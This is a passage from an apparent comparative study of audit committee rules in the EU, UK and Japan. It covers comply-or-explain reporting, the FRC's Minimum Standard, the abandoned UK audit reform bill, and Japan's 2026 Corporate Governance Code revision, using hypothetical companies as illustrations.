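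The gap does not prove that committees misreported, because the two sources cover different years and companies, and the study suggests that legal exceptions explain some of the cases. But only about a third of the committees in the later survey had reviewed the company's calculation of the cap, so many of the others may not have known whether the auditor had exceeded it.

### How national authorities check

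The authorities know far more about auditors than about audit committees. In 2021 they reviewed 737 audit files of public-interest entities and found an average of 2.6 deficiencies per file. Their information about audit committees came largely from the questionnaire.

Audit committees see little of what inspectors find. Article 39 requires committees to consider any inspection findings when they monitor the audit, but only 17% of those surveyed had used them. More than half said that no findings were available or that they had no access to them, and 30% had not asked. The authorities are partly responsible for this failure, because committees cannot consider findings they have not seen.

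The directive requires each member state to make it possible to fine people and companies when an authority finds a breach, and to bar a member of a public-interest entity's administrative or management body from such posts for up to three years. The provision on bans does not mention supervisory boards, where German audit committee members sit, although member states may add other powers. The EU's list of penalties does not include delisting, which is the American penalty.

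The monitoring report concluded that committees had generally improved since the previous survey and recommended that the EU consider harmonising and strengthening the authorities' oversight of them.

Companies and other respondents to a Commission consultation before that report had rated corporate governance the weakest part of the EU's reporting system (ICAEW, *Corporate reporting framework 'effective', with opportunities for improvement*, 2022). The Commission then ordered a further study, completed by Thomadakis, Korenblit and Nagtegaal (*Study on the effectiveness of the framework for corporate governance*, 2025). According to Accountancy Europe's *Audit policy update* (2025), the study found that differences in audit committees' independence and expertise affect how well they oversee auditors. In a separate commentary, Thomadakis (2025) defended the European mix of common principles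 and local flexibility, but accepted that it can produce uneven disclosure, oversight and liability.

When the European Commission published its *Study on the effectiveness of the framework for corporate governance* (2025), it wrote that it saw no need "at this stage" to reopen the legislation, and it chose to promote good practice instead. This left any tightening of the rules on committee membership to national governments such as Germany's, which had changed its law in 2021 after the payments company Wirecard collapsed.

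The EU is more likely to act on supervision. CEAOB (2026) reported that in March 2026 the national authorities discussed their written response to a Commission consultation on strengthening audit supervision. Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* dates the consultation to April and describes a possible initiative later in the year to make national supervisors' practices more alike. Supervisors' enforcement powers and penalties still differ from country to country.

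## The United Kingdom: a code that asks for more than the law

Before it left the EU, the UK wrote the directive's audit committee rule into the rulebook of its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where it remains. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which descends from Cadbury's three-page code, goes further and recommends a fully independent committee. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, writes the Code and in 2023 issued a separate standard on how the committee should deal with the outside auditor.

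### The rule that binds

The FCA's audit committee rule, *DTR 7.1 Audit committees*, is in the disclosure part of its Handbook. It closely follows Article 39 of the directive, with the same requirements on independence, expertise and tasks. A company must also publish which body does the committee's work and who sits on it.

The British rule lacks the directive's waiver, which lets a country drop the requirements for an independent majority and an independent chair. Its exemptions, listed in the FCA's *DTR 1B.1 Application and purpose (Corporate governance)*, cover the same four types of company as the directive's.

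Two of the three members of Halden's committee are independent, so if Halden were listed in London, it would pass as long as one of those two was chair and the committee had the right expertise.

### The duty to report against the Code

The Code has no legal force, but the FCA's Listing Rules require companies to report against it. The FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires two statements, one for each kind of text in the Code.

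The Code's Principles are short and general. One is that the board should have formal and transparent policies to ensure that the auditors are independent and effective. A company cannot reject a Principle, and it must describe how it has applied the Principles in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. The Provisions are more specific, and a company may depart from any of them if it names the Provision, explains its reasons and, for a continuing Provision, gives the period of the departure.

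The same duty covers overseas companies with shares in the main listing category for commercial companies. Kurohama, the Japanese machine-parts maker, would have to disclose that it has kansayaku instead of a committee of non-executive directors, and explain why. The Code would not require it to meet anything like the six conditions that the SEC attached to its exemption for boards of auditors. But Kurohama would have to report a departure from the Code every year, whereas the SEC accepts a qualifying board of auditors as a substitute.

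The auditors must review what the company reports about the audit committee Provisions before the annual report is published. They do not have to do this for most of the Code. The review is slightly awkward because the auditors are checking statements about the committee that recommends whether to keep them.

### What the Code recommends

Provision 24 of the 2024 Code recommends an audit committee of at least three independent non-executive directors (White & Case, 2024). Two are enough at a company that was outside the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market, throughout the previous year. The chair of the board should not be a member, and at least one member should have recent and relevant financial experience.

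Provision 24 mostly uses "should", but its last sentence says the committee as a whole "shall" have competence relevant to the company's sector. The change of verb makes no difference within the Code, because a company may depart from any Provision. But DTR 7.1 contains the same requirement, so a company that departed from that sentence would break a binding rule however good its explanation. The same is true of a committee without an independent majority. Comply or explain therefore applies only where the Code is stricter than DTR 7.1. A FTSE 350 company can explain a committee of two, a board chair who sits on it, or Halden's consultant.

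In guidance attached to the binding rule, DTR 7.1, the FCA takes the view that a company complying with four of the Code's Provisions satisfies almost all of the rule, apart from the duty to disclose who the audit committee's members are.

The Code's test of independence leaves more to judgment than the SEC's. Provision 10 lists circumstances that count against a director's independence, such as close family ties with senior employees, more than nine years on the board, or a material business relationship with the company in the past three years. The last of these also applies to a partner in a firm that has such a relationship. The SEC bars a fee of any size, but under the Code the relationship has to be material. A board may also decide that a director is independent despite these circumstances if it gives a clear explanation.

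Halden therefore has two ways to keep its consultant. It can accept that the consultant is not independent and disclose a departure from Provision 24, or the board can declare the consultant independent, explain that judgement under Provision 10, and report full compliance with the Code. Investors should get an explanation either way, but a reader who counts only disclosed departures would miss Halden if it took the second route.

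Provisions 25 and 26 cover the committee's tasks and what the annual report should contain about them. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the whole board should declare under Provision 29 whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* compares this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The British declaration also covers controls outside financial reporting, but the external auditor does not have to attest to it. The SEC enforces the American requirement, while in the UK the Listing Rules require a report, which shareholders consider.

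### The Minimum Standard

The newest layer is *Audit Committees and the External Audit: Minimum Standard*, which the FRC published in May 2023 for FTSE 350 companies. It mostly covers choosing and supervising the audit firm, and is far more detailed than the Code.

When the audit goes out to tender, the committee should run the process, with management in a supporting role. All its members should take part throughout, not only in the final presentations. They should choose on quality, not on price or "perceived cultural fit", and should consider running the tender without seeing the price. They should not exclude firms outside the four largest without good reason. They should then give the board two candidates and a justified preference for one.

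During the audit, the committee should collect evidence of when the auditor challenged management and what happened next. It should also ask the auditor about inspection findings. If a regulator has inspected the company's own audit, the annual report should describe the findings and what the auditor is doing about them. Few committees in the EU survey had used such findings. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) found that British committees were disclosing more about inspections of their audits, and that some companies had adopted the standard early.

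The standard is not binding. Deloitte's *Audit Committees and the External Audit Minimum Standard issued* explains that the FRC cannot enforce it until Parliament creates a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA). Until then, it applies on a comply-or-explain basis. The 2024 Code brought the standard into Provisions 25 and 26 from January 2025. According to CMS's *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code and guidance* (2024), this extended it on the same basis to every company that reports against the Code.

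In practice, companies face less pressure than "comply or explain" suggests. In an appendix to *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the FRC advises that a company complies if it implements the points of the standard that are relevant to it and makes clear which it has and has not followed. It may add its reasons for leaving points out. Only a committee that follows none of the standard has to disclose a departure, and it must then disclose one from both Provisions. So a company could skip the price-blind tender, the second candidate and the evidence of challenge, list them as not followed, and still report full compliance.

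| Text | What it requires or recommends | May a company depart? |
|---|---|---|
| DTR 7.1 | An independent majority and chair, expertise, and a list of tasks | No |
| Listing Rules | A report on how the company applied the Principles and whether it followed the Provisions | No |
| Code, Principles | General aims, such as effective and independent auditors | No, but it decides how to apply them |
| Code, Provision 24 | Three independent members, or two at smaller companies | Yes, with reasons, down to the level of DTR 7.1 |
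| Minimum Standard | Detailed practice on tenders, oversight and reporting | Yes, and it need not disclose a departure if it follows the relevant points |

### The FRC's case for the Code

In a 2011 discussion document on corporate governance, the European Commission asked whether comply or explain was working. The FRC defended it, citing audit committees as one example. According to a summary by Hamilton, the FRC argued that British listed companies had almost universally set up fully independent audit committees before the 2006 directive. The directive required only one independent member, because the member states could not agree on more. On this account, a voluntary code produced a stricter result than the law.

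The PRA's *DTR 7 Corporate governance*, a copy of the rule as it stood in 2012 in the banking regulator's rulebook, requires one independent member and one who is competent in accounting or auditing, and says these can be different people. The 2006 directive required both qualities in the same person, so the British rule was looser than the European one on that point. The UK set a very low binding minimum and relied on the Code for the rest.

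The part about practice is harder to test, because Hamilton's summary gives no figures and the FRC was defending its own code. More recent evidence is consistent with the claim. In the FRC's 2025 sample of 100 companies, nine disclosed a departure from the audit committee Provision, and most of those departures were temporary. That Provision also covers the committee's size and the board chair's membership, so some of the nine may have had only independent members. But this evidence comes from almost two decades later and depends on companies reporting honestly.

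The larger problem is that the FRC compared British practice with a European legal minimum, which companies in other countries could also exceed. A fair comparison would be between what British and continental companies actually did. The directive was weak because many governments had to agree on one text, but a mandate can be strict. The American one was, and some of the largest British companies already had to meet it because they had American listings, whatever the Code recommended.

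A narrower claim still holds. Where lawmakers cannot agree on a strict rule, a code may bring most companies up to the stricter standard anyway. The FRC told the Commission that comply or explain depends on a legal duty to disclose, and that the real question was how to combine codes and law.

The FRC also argued that it could update the Code faster than any legislature could change the law, and that it could raise standards gradually. It normally reviewed the Code every two years. It recommended board evaluations in 2003, when few firms offered to carry them out, and then external reviews as that market grew. Updates have since slowed, with six years between the 2018 and 2024 editions.

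### What the annual samples show

Each year the FRC picks 100 companies at random from the FTSE 350 and the smaller listed companies and reads their annual reports. The number that disclosed at least one departure from the Code fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025).

Much of the fall from 73 to 25 probably comes from a single Provision on executive pensions rather than a general rise in compliance. The 2018 Code recommended that executives' pension contributions be in line with those of the workforce, and a company that contributed more for its chief executive had to disclose a departure until it changed the arrangement. The FRC notes that this Provision had historically attracted many explanations, but in the 2025 review only three companies gave one.

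The FRC's totals count companies, not individual departures, so they don't show exactly how much of the fall this explains. A company that had ended its departure on pensions but kept a long-serving chair stayed in the total. However, the figures show little sign of a general move towards compliance. The total fell from 28 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples of this size, while departures on chair tenure, external board reviews and audit committees all increased.

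Most of the nine audit committee departures in 2025 resulted from changes on the board. If a director resigns without notice, a committee of three drops to two, and the company explains the gap until it finds a replacement. The SEC handled a similar problem by writing a time-limited exception for members who lose their independence for reasons outside their control. Under the British system, nobody has to foresee such cases. But the Code sets no deadline, so investors have to notice if a temporary gap lasts three years.

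The number of companies disclosing a departure then rose to 39 of 100 in the first review under the 2024 Code, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual board performance reviews. The increase of 14 is slightly larger than chance would usually produce between two random samples of 100. The FRC also looked separately at small companies for the first time and found slightly more departures among them, so the mix of companies may explain some of the increase.

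The FRC welcomed the increase as evidence that companies were using the Code's flexibility. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes the totals difficult to interpret, because a low total can mean either that companies follow the Code or that they hide their departures from it. In 2021 the problem was plainly hidden departures. HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) describes how the FRC found an unexpectedly high number of companies claiming full compliance that their own reports did not support. A company that corrects such a claim raises the total without changing its governance.

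In a later review, the FRC found that companies were reporting departures more openly, according to The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed*. But in its 2026 guidance, the FRC still mentions several companies that reported full compliance despite a clear departure.

### What counts as an explanation

The FRC has complained about the quality of explanations for years. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that in its 2023 review the regulator found boilerplate explanations, some departures with no explanation, and others where the company gave only a date for complying. Three years later the FRC still described the quality as inconsistent.

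The March 2026 guidance sets out five things that a good explanation should do:

- give the background, including which Provision the company has departed from
- give a convincing reason for the alternative it has chosen
- consider the risks and describe what the company is doing about them
- state whether the departure is temporary and, if so, when it will end
- be understandable and persuasive.

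The FRC offers these as a checklist and leaves each company to decide how fully to address them. Its example of a good explanation comes from Rolls-Royce. In 2020 the company appointed a pay committee chair who had served on the committee for five months instead of the recommended twelve. Its explanation gave the dates, the number of meetings she had attended and her earlier experience in human resources. The FRC credits the company with considering the risks, although the explanation does not name any.

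Halden could write:

> The Board considers that its audit committee has an appropriate balance of skills and experience, and continues to benefit from the contribution of all its members.

This resembles the vague explanations that the FRC quotes from real annual reports, and it fails every item on the list except perhaps plain language. A version that took the checklist seriously would be uncomfortable to publish:

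> We do not comply with Provision 24. One of our three committee members is a partner in a firm that we paid £400,000 last year for advice on our stock systems. We kept her because neither of the other members has worked in our industry. She leaves the room when the committee discusses stock valuation. We are recruiting a replacement and expect to comply by next June.

An investor can use that to ask why recruitment takes so long, or whether a consultant with that much income at stake will be frank about anything else.

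No regulator will make Halden publish the better version. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) describes the Code as "not a rulebook" and leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and to hold directors to account if it is not. The FRC defended this arrangement in 2011, when the Commission floated letting regulators intervene over inadequate explanations. The FRC feared that companies would start clearing their explanations with the regulator and that shareholders would drop out of the process. It would accept only a procedure for shareholders to refer a plainly deficient explanation to the regulator after talking to the company had failed.

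Leaving the judgement to investors works badly if they mark companies down for any departure from the Code. The 2026 guidance suggests that this happens. The FRC writes that some people have turned the Code into a compliance exercise from which companies feel they cannot depart, and it urges shareholders and proxy advisers (firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings) to build flexibility into their voting policies. It even says that an explanation is evidence of better governance than box-ticking is. That may be true of good explanations, but the FRC also says that many explanations are not good.

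### The audit reform bill

The attempt to give audit committee standards legal force began with the collapse of the contractor Carillion in January 2018. The government commissioned Sir John Kingman to review the FRC that April. According to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*, Kingman concluded that the regulator was not fit for purpose and lacked clear statutory authority. The Competition and Markets Authority examined the audit market, and Sir Donald Brydon reviewed what an audit should be.

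The competition authority proposed that the regulator be able to set mandatory standards for audit committees and check that they complied, and the government accepted this in 2019, according to BDO's *Minimum standard for Audit Committees in relation to external audit*. After a further consultation, the government planned to replace the FRC with ARGA and give the new body these powers. The FRC wrote the Minimum Standard in direct response to that plan (FRC, 2023). The standard would become mandatory for the FTSE 350 once ARGA existed, while other companies that report against the Code could continue to comply or explain, according to the plan described in HSF Kramer's *FRC publishes new minimum standard for FTSE 350 audit committees* (2023).

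Successive governments then cut the reform back. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* lists the parts that had already been dropped, such as a requirement to publish a resilience statement. The directors' statement on internal controls could have gone into law, but it went into the Code instead, as Provision 29.

The King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, had promised a bill on the remaining reforms. In July 2025 ministers confirmed that they would not publish a draft in that session of Parliament. In September they signalled a consultation for the autumn, but *UK Corporate Governance reform* (Slaughter and May, 2026) noted that it had still not appeared in early January 2026. On 19 January the government abandoned the reforms, and McDougall (2026), in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, told the House of Commons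 Business and Trade Committee that the government would not consult on them either.

The minister gave three reasons. Some of the reforms would raise costs for business, and the government's priority was growth. The need was less pressing, because audits and their regulation had improved considerably since Carillion. And parliamentary time was short.

The second reason amounts to a claim that the threat of legislation, together with softer measures, had already achieved much of what legislation was meant to achieve. McDougall offered no evidence about audit committees in particular. The argument is also risky, because companies had a reason to adopt the Minimum Standard early while they expected it to become law, and that reason has now gone. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) reports that the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors called the decision deeply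 disappointing and urged the government to give the FRC the powers to do its job.

McDougall promised to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing "as soon as parliamentary time allows", and the FRC welcomed this. But that would not necessarily give the FRC power over audit committees, and McDougall did not mention mandatory standards for them in the letter. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced a replacement bill for either purpose. A FTSE 350 company that ignores the Minimum Standard entirely must disclose two departures and give its reasons, but the FRC cannot order it to do more.

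## Japan: three board forms and a code rewritten in 2026

Under the Companies Act, Japan's main company statute, a listed company chooses one of three board forms, which determines its kind of audit body. In one form, the people who audit the directors sit outside the board, while in the other two they sit on a board committee. Japan's Corporate Governance Code then adds comply-or-explain recommendations. The Tokyo Stock Exchange and the Financial Services Agency (FSA), the government's financial regulator, published a heavily revised version of the Code on 21 July 2026.

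### Who audits whom

In all three forms, one body within the company oversees the outside audit firm and checks how the directors and executives do their jobs, including whether they obey the law.

In the traditional form, which Kurohama uses, this body is the kansayaku board. Its members serve four-year terms, and the directors need the existing kansayaku's consent before they put new candidates to the shareholders. Kansayaku attend board meetings but have no vote. They can demand information from directors and employees, and can ask a court to stop a director from doing something illegal that would seriously harm the company. If Kurohama's kansayaku conclude that its president should go, they can tell the board, but only the directors can remove him from the post.

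The law reserves at least half of the seats for outsiders and requires at least one full-time kansayaku. According to the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Japan's Corporate Governance Code* (2026), the aim is to combine independence with good access to information. The full-time member is often a former employee who knows where to find information within the company.

In a company with a supervisory committee, a form available since 2015, at least three directors do the auditing, and most of them must be outside directors. Shareholders elect them separately from the other directors. Committee members vote on all board decisions, including who runs the company. The committee can also give the shareholders' meeting its opinion on the other directors' nomination and pay. None of its members has to work full-time.

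A company with three committees separates oversight from management more sharply. The board appoints executive officers, called shikkoyaku, to run the business, and can dismiss them at any time. It also appoints directors to the nomination, audit and remuneration committees, each of which must have a majority of outside directors. Executives cannot sit on the audit committee. The nomination committee chooses the director candidates that shareholders vote on, and the full board cannot overrule it.

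| | Kansayaku board | Supervisory committee | Three committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the audit body | At least three kansayaku, who are not directors | At least three directors | At least three directors |
| Who appoints them | Shareholders | Shareholders, in a separate vote | The board, from among the directors |
| Who can remove them | Shareholders, by a two-thirds vote | Shareholders, by a two-thirds vote | The board can take them off the committee |
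| Term | Four years | Two years | One year |
| Outside members | At least half | A majority | A majority |
| Vote on the board | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part in dismissing top managers | Can only advise the board | Vote as directors | Vote as directors |
| Prime and Standard companies, July 2024 | 1,737 | 1,415 | 92 |

The audit body cannot dismiss a manager on its own in any of the three forms. A committee member's vote helps only if enough other directors agree, so two outside directors on a board with eight executives can do little more than kansayaku could. Even the three-committee form does not guarantee effective oversight, since Toshiba had it when its accounting scandal came to light in 2015.

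Japan's legal test for an outside director is also less demanding than the American test for an independent one. It depends mainly on whether the person holds or recently held a job in the company's group, or is a close relative of someone who runs or controls it. Consulting fees are not part of the test, so all three members of Halden's audit committee, including the consultant, would probably count as outside directors. To count as an independent director, an outside director must also meet the exchange's criteria, and the company must determine that the person has no likely conflict of interest with its shareholders.

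### Why the middle form spread

The numbers in the table come from the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *TSE-Listed Companies White Paper on Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), which draws on companies' own governance reports. They cover the Prime market (the top tier) and the Standard market (the middle tier), but not the 587 companies on the Growth market, which is for younger companies. Across all three markets, the share of companies with kansayaku boards fell by 9.5 percentage points between 2021 and 2024, to 55.2%, while the share with a supervisory committee rose by 9.2 points, to 42.3%.

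The exchange thinks the Code may have helped cause this shift. In 2021 the Code raised the recommended number of independent directors for companies on the Prime market from two to a third of the board. The following year, many smaller companies moved to the Standard market and for the first time came under the recommendation to have two independent directors. Outside kansayaku count towards neither number because they are not directors, but they do count if the company abolishes its kansayaku board and gives them seats on a supervisory committee.

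Suppose that Kurohama is on the Prime market and has six directors, only one of them independent. It needs one more independent director to follow the recommendation. It could recruit someone, or it could appoint its two outside kansayaku and the former factory manager as directors and form a supervisory committee from the three. If both outsiders meet the exchange's independence criteria, Kurohama would then have nine directors, three of them independent, and would follow the recommendation without recruiting anyone. However, it would lose the SEC's exemption for boards of auditors.

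The switch also means a company needs fewer outsiders in later years. A Standard company with kansayaku needs at least four, two as kansayaku and two as independent directors, to satisfy both the law and the Code. With a supervisory committee, the same two people can fill both roles.

The economy ministry's guidelines ask companies that convert kansayaku in this way to consider whether these people can also do a director's wider job. Some evidence suggests that many companies changed their structure without changing their thinking much. When the Tokyo Stock Exchange searched companies' statements of their basic views on governance, 37.4% of those with a supervisory committee mentioned monitoring or supervision, compared with 34.8% of those with kansayaku and 63.2% of those with three committees. A keyword count is a crude measure, though, and cannot show how boards behave.

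The Code does not favour any of the three forms. If the exchange is right about the cause, a recommendation about the number of independent directors changed the kind of audit body that many companies have, although that was not its purpose.

The three-committee form remains rare, although 9.8% of the companies in the JPX-Nikkei 400, an index of leading companies, use it. A likely reason for its rarity is that a president who adopts it gives a committee dominated by outsiders the final say on board nominations.

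### A code attached to the listing rules

In June 2014, the Japanese cabinet called for a corporate governance code as part of its economic growth strategy. A panel of experts set up by the FSA and the exchange finished it the following March, and it took effect in June 2015. The panel hoped the code would make boards more willing to take sensible risks, as well as prevent misconduct.

Several mandatory rules were already in place. The exchange made governance reports compulsory in 2006. In 2007 it began requiring basic structures, such as a kansayaku board and an outside auditor, even at companies on its markets for young businesses. Since 2009 every listed company has needed at least one independent director or independent kansayaku.

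The Code is an appendix to the exchange's listing regulations. Rule 436-3 requires Prime and Standard companies to implement every principle of the Code or explain in their governance report why they do not. Growth companies have to do this only for the general principles. Koide (2022) points out in *２０２１年改訂コーポレートガバナンス・コード* that a company that neither complies nor explains breaks the listing rules, and that the exchange can then take measures such as a public announcement.

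Japan's Code adds much less to the law on audit bodies than Britain's does. Japan's Companies Act determines almost everything about who sits on them. The Code mainly adds that kansayaku should have suitable experience and knowledge, and that at least one should have sufficient expertise in finance and accounting. It recommends independent majorities on the nomination and remuneration committees that Prime companies set up voluntarily, but not on the audit body.

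### What companies reported

Before the 2026 revision, the Code had 83 principles in three tiers: 5 general principles, 31 principles and 47 more detailed supplementary principles. The exchange's white paper gives compliance rates for all of them.

All 3,244 companies on the Prime and Standard markets reported that they complied with General Principle 1, which asks companies to take "appropriate measures to fully secure shareholder rights". Few boards would report that they fail to do this. Growth companies report only against principles this broad, so their reports give investors little information.

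Compliance was much lower where the Code's provisions were specific. 58.5% of companies reported complying with the supplementary principle on electronic voting, which covered an online voting platform for institutional investors and English translations of meeting notices. The rate was 93.1% on the Prime market and 23.1% on the Standard market.

The gap does not necessarily mean that Standard companies are less well governed. The principle applied more firmly to Prime companies, and it let companies consider how many institutional and foreign shareholders they had. Foreigners own at least 30% of the shares at 17.4% of Prime companies but only 2.6% of Standard companies. Many of the roughly 1,230 Standard companies that departed from the principle may have had a good reason, because few of their shareholders would have used the platform.

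A company with a good reason for not complying still has to state it in its explanation. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's 2025 white paper describes companies that wrote "under consideration" for several years and took no further action. In March 2023, the exchange had responded to such cases by publishing guidance with examples of common explanations it considers inadequate.

"Under consideration" is an especially convenient boilerplate explanation. It suggests that the company accepts the recommendation and will follow it eventually, so investors have no argument against the recommendation to dispute. It also omits the date for complying, which is an item on the FRC's checklist.

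### From 83 principles to 30

The FSA and the exchange began reviewing the Code in October 2025. News coverage of the revision focused on the cut from 83 principles to 30. The revised text contains 4 general principles and 26 principles, which matches the count in Suzuki (2026), *ガバナンス･コード改訂のパブコメ注目点*. The revision merges the former fifth general principle, on dialogue with shareholders, into the first and drops supplementary principles as a category.

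The content shrank less than the number of principles did. The FSA and the exchange promoted some supplementary principles, merged others into longer principles, and deleted some that repeated the law or other parts of the Code. They moved much of the rest into new Interpretive Guidance, which gives the background to the principles and describes good ways to carry them out. Companies should refer to the guidance but do not have to follow it or explain why they have not.

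For example, Principle 1.2 still recommends an electronic voting platform for Prime companies, which must offer it or explain why they do not. For Standard companies, the recommendation now appears only in the guidance, so the roughly 1,230 that departed from the old version can stop explaining without changing how they hold votes. Reported compliance will rise as a result, much as it probably did in Britain once companies had settled their executives' pensions.

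Merging principles creates a different problem. Principle 1.2 now covers accurate information, the timing of shareholder meetings, the submission of the annual report and the voting platform. A company that falls short on one of these must decide whether it has failed to comply with the whole principle, and two companies with the same practices may decide differently.

The revised Code also has a longer preamble on how to use comply or explain. It warns that "a superficial explanation using boiler-plate expressions" is inconsistent with the approach. The preface to the 2015 proposal for the Code had already objected to explanations in standard wording, but companies still went on to write "under consideration". More unusually, the preamble also warns against complying for the sake of form, and says a company should sometimes choose to explain even though it could comply on paper.

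The preamble encourages companies that comply to describe what they have done and why they think it satisfies the principle. The Japanese text of Rule 436-3 does not require this. A company must only implement each principle or explain why it does not. English readers could easily conclude that the 2026 amendment added a duty to explain compliance, because the translation in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Revisions to Securities Listing Regulations* (2026) requires companies to explain their "reasons for such compliance or non-compliance". The exchange's *有価証券上場規程の一部改正新旧対照表* (2026), which sets the old and new rules side by side, shows that the Japanese wording of this requirement did not change. The amendment only removed supplementary principles from the list of what Prime and Standard companies must report on.

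The Financial Services Agency's *スチュワードシップ・コード署名機関の皆様へ コーポレートガバナンス・コードの改訂について* (2026) asks the institutions that have signed Japan's code for investors to welcome careful explanations. The agency considers it inappropriate to press a company to act merely because of the Corporate Governance Code's wording. The FRC had made much the same appeal to British investors four months earlier.

### What changed for audit bodies

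Most of the Code's detail on outside auditors has moved into the guidance. Under the 2021 version, a kansayaku board had to set standards for choosing and evaluating the audit firm and check the firm's independence and expertise. Together with the board of directors, it had to make sure the auditors had enough time, could meet the chief executive and finance director, and would get a proper response if they found misconduct. A company that did not do all of this had to explain why.

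Under Principle 3.3, companies are now expected only to recognise the auditors' responsibility to shareholders and investors and to take "appropriate steps to secure the proper execution of audits". If Kurohama's kansayaku have no standards for evaluating the audit firm, the company can still decide that it complies with the principle, and investors may never learn that the standards are missing. In Britain, by contrast, the FRC incorporated the Minimum Standard into its Code.

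The draft revision also deleted a passage on the kansayaku's powers over the appointment and dismissal of kansayaku and outside auditors, and over audit fees. The drafters thought a general call for kansayaku to exercise their powers "positively and proactively" covered the point. The Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association, the national association of kansayaku, disagreed. It argued in *「コーポレートガバナンス・コード（改訂案）」に対する意見* (2026) that those words describe an attitude without specifying which powers kansayaku have. The code had mentioned powers over the kansayaku's own appointment and pay only since 2021, and the association thought the mention reminded both managers and kansayaku why those powers matter.

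The association asked the FSA and the exchange to keep the passage or at least put it in the guidance, and they put it in the guidance. It also wanted the guidance on outside auditors to recommend a fee large enough to protect the auditors' independence, but the final text doesn't include this. The kansayaku keep their legal powers regardless of the code, and directors still need the kansayaku's consent to the audit fee.

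The new Code also drops, without replacement, the 2021 Code's advice that directors and kansayaku consider consulting outside specialists at the company's expense. This probably matters little for kansayaku, who can already claim the costs of their work under the Companies Act. But the Code is now less explicit than the SEC's rule about who pays for advisers.

The FSA and the exchange put more stress on internal audit. *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (Financial Services Agency and Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2026) relays the view that a company must strengthen internal audit when it replaces its kansayaku board with one of the committee forms. Such a company no longer needs a full-time member on its audit body, and a body of three part-time outsiders will depend on the internal auditors for much of its information. The guidance recommends that internal audit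 report directly to both the board and the kansayaku board, and companies with committees should apply this to their own structure. Until 2026, however, companies had to follow that recommendation or explain why they did not.

### The argument over guidance

The exchange consulted on the draft from 10 April to 15 May 2026, and 147 individuals and organisations responded. It divided their submissions into 853 comments and published them with its replies in a 454-page document, according to Kamio's *CGコードでの上場会社と投資家の注目点は？* (2026). Most respondents supported the direction of the revision. Much of the disagreement was about whether companies could really treat the guidance as optional.

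A February draft had described the guidance as "one with the principles" and part of the Code. Members of the expert panel feared that this would turn the guidance into a further set of principles, and the drafters removed the sentence. But much of the guidance still uses "should", as the principles do. Several respondents asked for softer wording, such as "it is desirable". The exchange replied that it had kept the old wording in provisions moved from the principles so that nobody would think it had relaxed them.

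Suzuki doubts that the formal exemption will protect companies. Fund managers and proxy advisers could use the guidance as a checklist and treat any company that falls short as badly governed. Listed companies had the same worry, and some asked the exchange to make clear that a company would not be marked down for not implementing the guidance.

Other respondents feared that companies would rely too heavily on the exemption. A study group at Pronexus, which helps companies with their disclosures, warned in *コーポレートガバナンス・コード改訂案に対する意見* (2026) that companies would stop giving explanations investors need. It thought the drafters had not properly separated the principles from the guidance, especially in the chapter on boards. Some members of the expert panel had also cautioned against cutting too much too quickly, according to the Financial Services Agency's *事務局説明資料* (2026). In response to such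 concerns, the preamble states that it would be wrong to assume that the moved or deleted provisions are no longer important.

The FSA and the exchange want companies to take the guidance seriously, but they don't want investors to penalise a company just for departing from it. An investor who knows the company well can judge a departure on its merits, but a fund that votes at a thousand shareholder meetings in June will find it much easier to use a checklist. Companies that expect this will probably follow the guidance whether or not it suits them.

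A shorter code may not save companies much work. One panel member suggested that the real burden had been uncertainty about what to do and how investors would react to an explanation. If so, a code that leaves more to each company's judgement could add to that burden.

Kamio counted 73 comments on the revision from listed companies and 164 from institutional investors. The companies worried mostly about practical burdens, while many investors wanted stricter principles. Some investors asked the exchange to turn parts of the guidance back into principles. Others wanted boards with a majority of independent directors and key committees made up solely of independent directors. If those committees had included audit committees, the change would have brought the Japanese recommendation close to the British one.

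The final Code still recommends that Prime companies without a controlling shareholder have one-third independent directors. In their joint statement, the FSA and the exchange only passed on the view that Prime companies competing globally should eventually have an independent majority.

Listed companies complained most often about the annual securities report, their main yearly filing for investors. Principle 1.2 now recommends submitting it before the shareholders' meeting, so that investors can read it before they vote. The guidance adds that companies should ideally submit it at least three weeks before the meeting. Companies objected that this would be very difficult under current law and might force them to hold their meetings later in the year. The FSA accepted that it would not be easy and promised to work with the justice ministry on simpler reporting and auditing requirements.

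The exchange also replied that a company should explain if it cannot easily submit the report before the meeting and therefore thinks it has not given shareholders proper conditions for voting. On that reading, a company that submits its report five days before the meeting can claim to comply, even though it misses the three-week target by more than two weeks. A company that submits it the day after the meeting would normally have to explain.

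### The deadline in July 2027

Companies must report against the revised Code by the end of July 2027. Until then they may submit a report based on the 2021 version if they label it as such, but they must replace it by the deadline. Investors will see both kinds of report for several months, and a company that seems to have fewer departures from the Code than its competitor may just have switched to the new version earlier.

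Reliable figures could take longer. The exchange publishes its white paper every two years, and the 2025 edition used data from July 2024. On the same schedule, the 2027 edition would use data from July 2026, when the revised Code was at most a few days old. Unless the exchange changes its timetable or publishes separate figures, the first white paper to cover the new Code fully will appear in 2029.

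## Three accounting failures under three systems: Carillion, Wirecard and Toshiba

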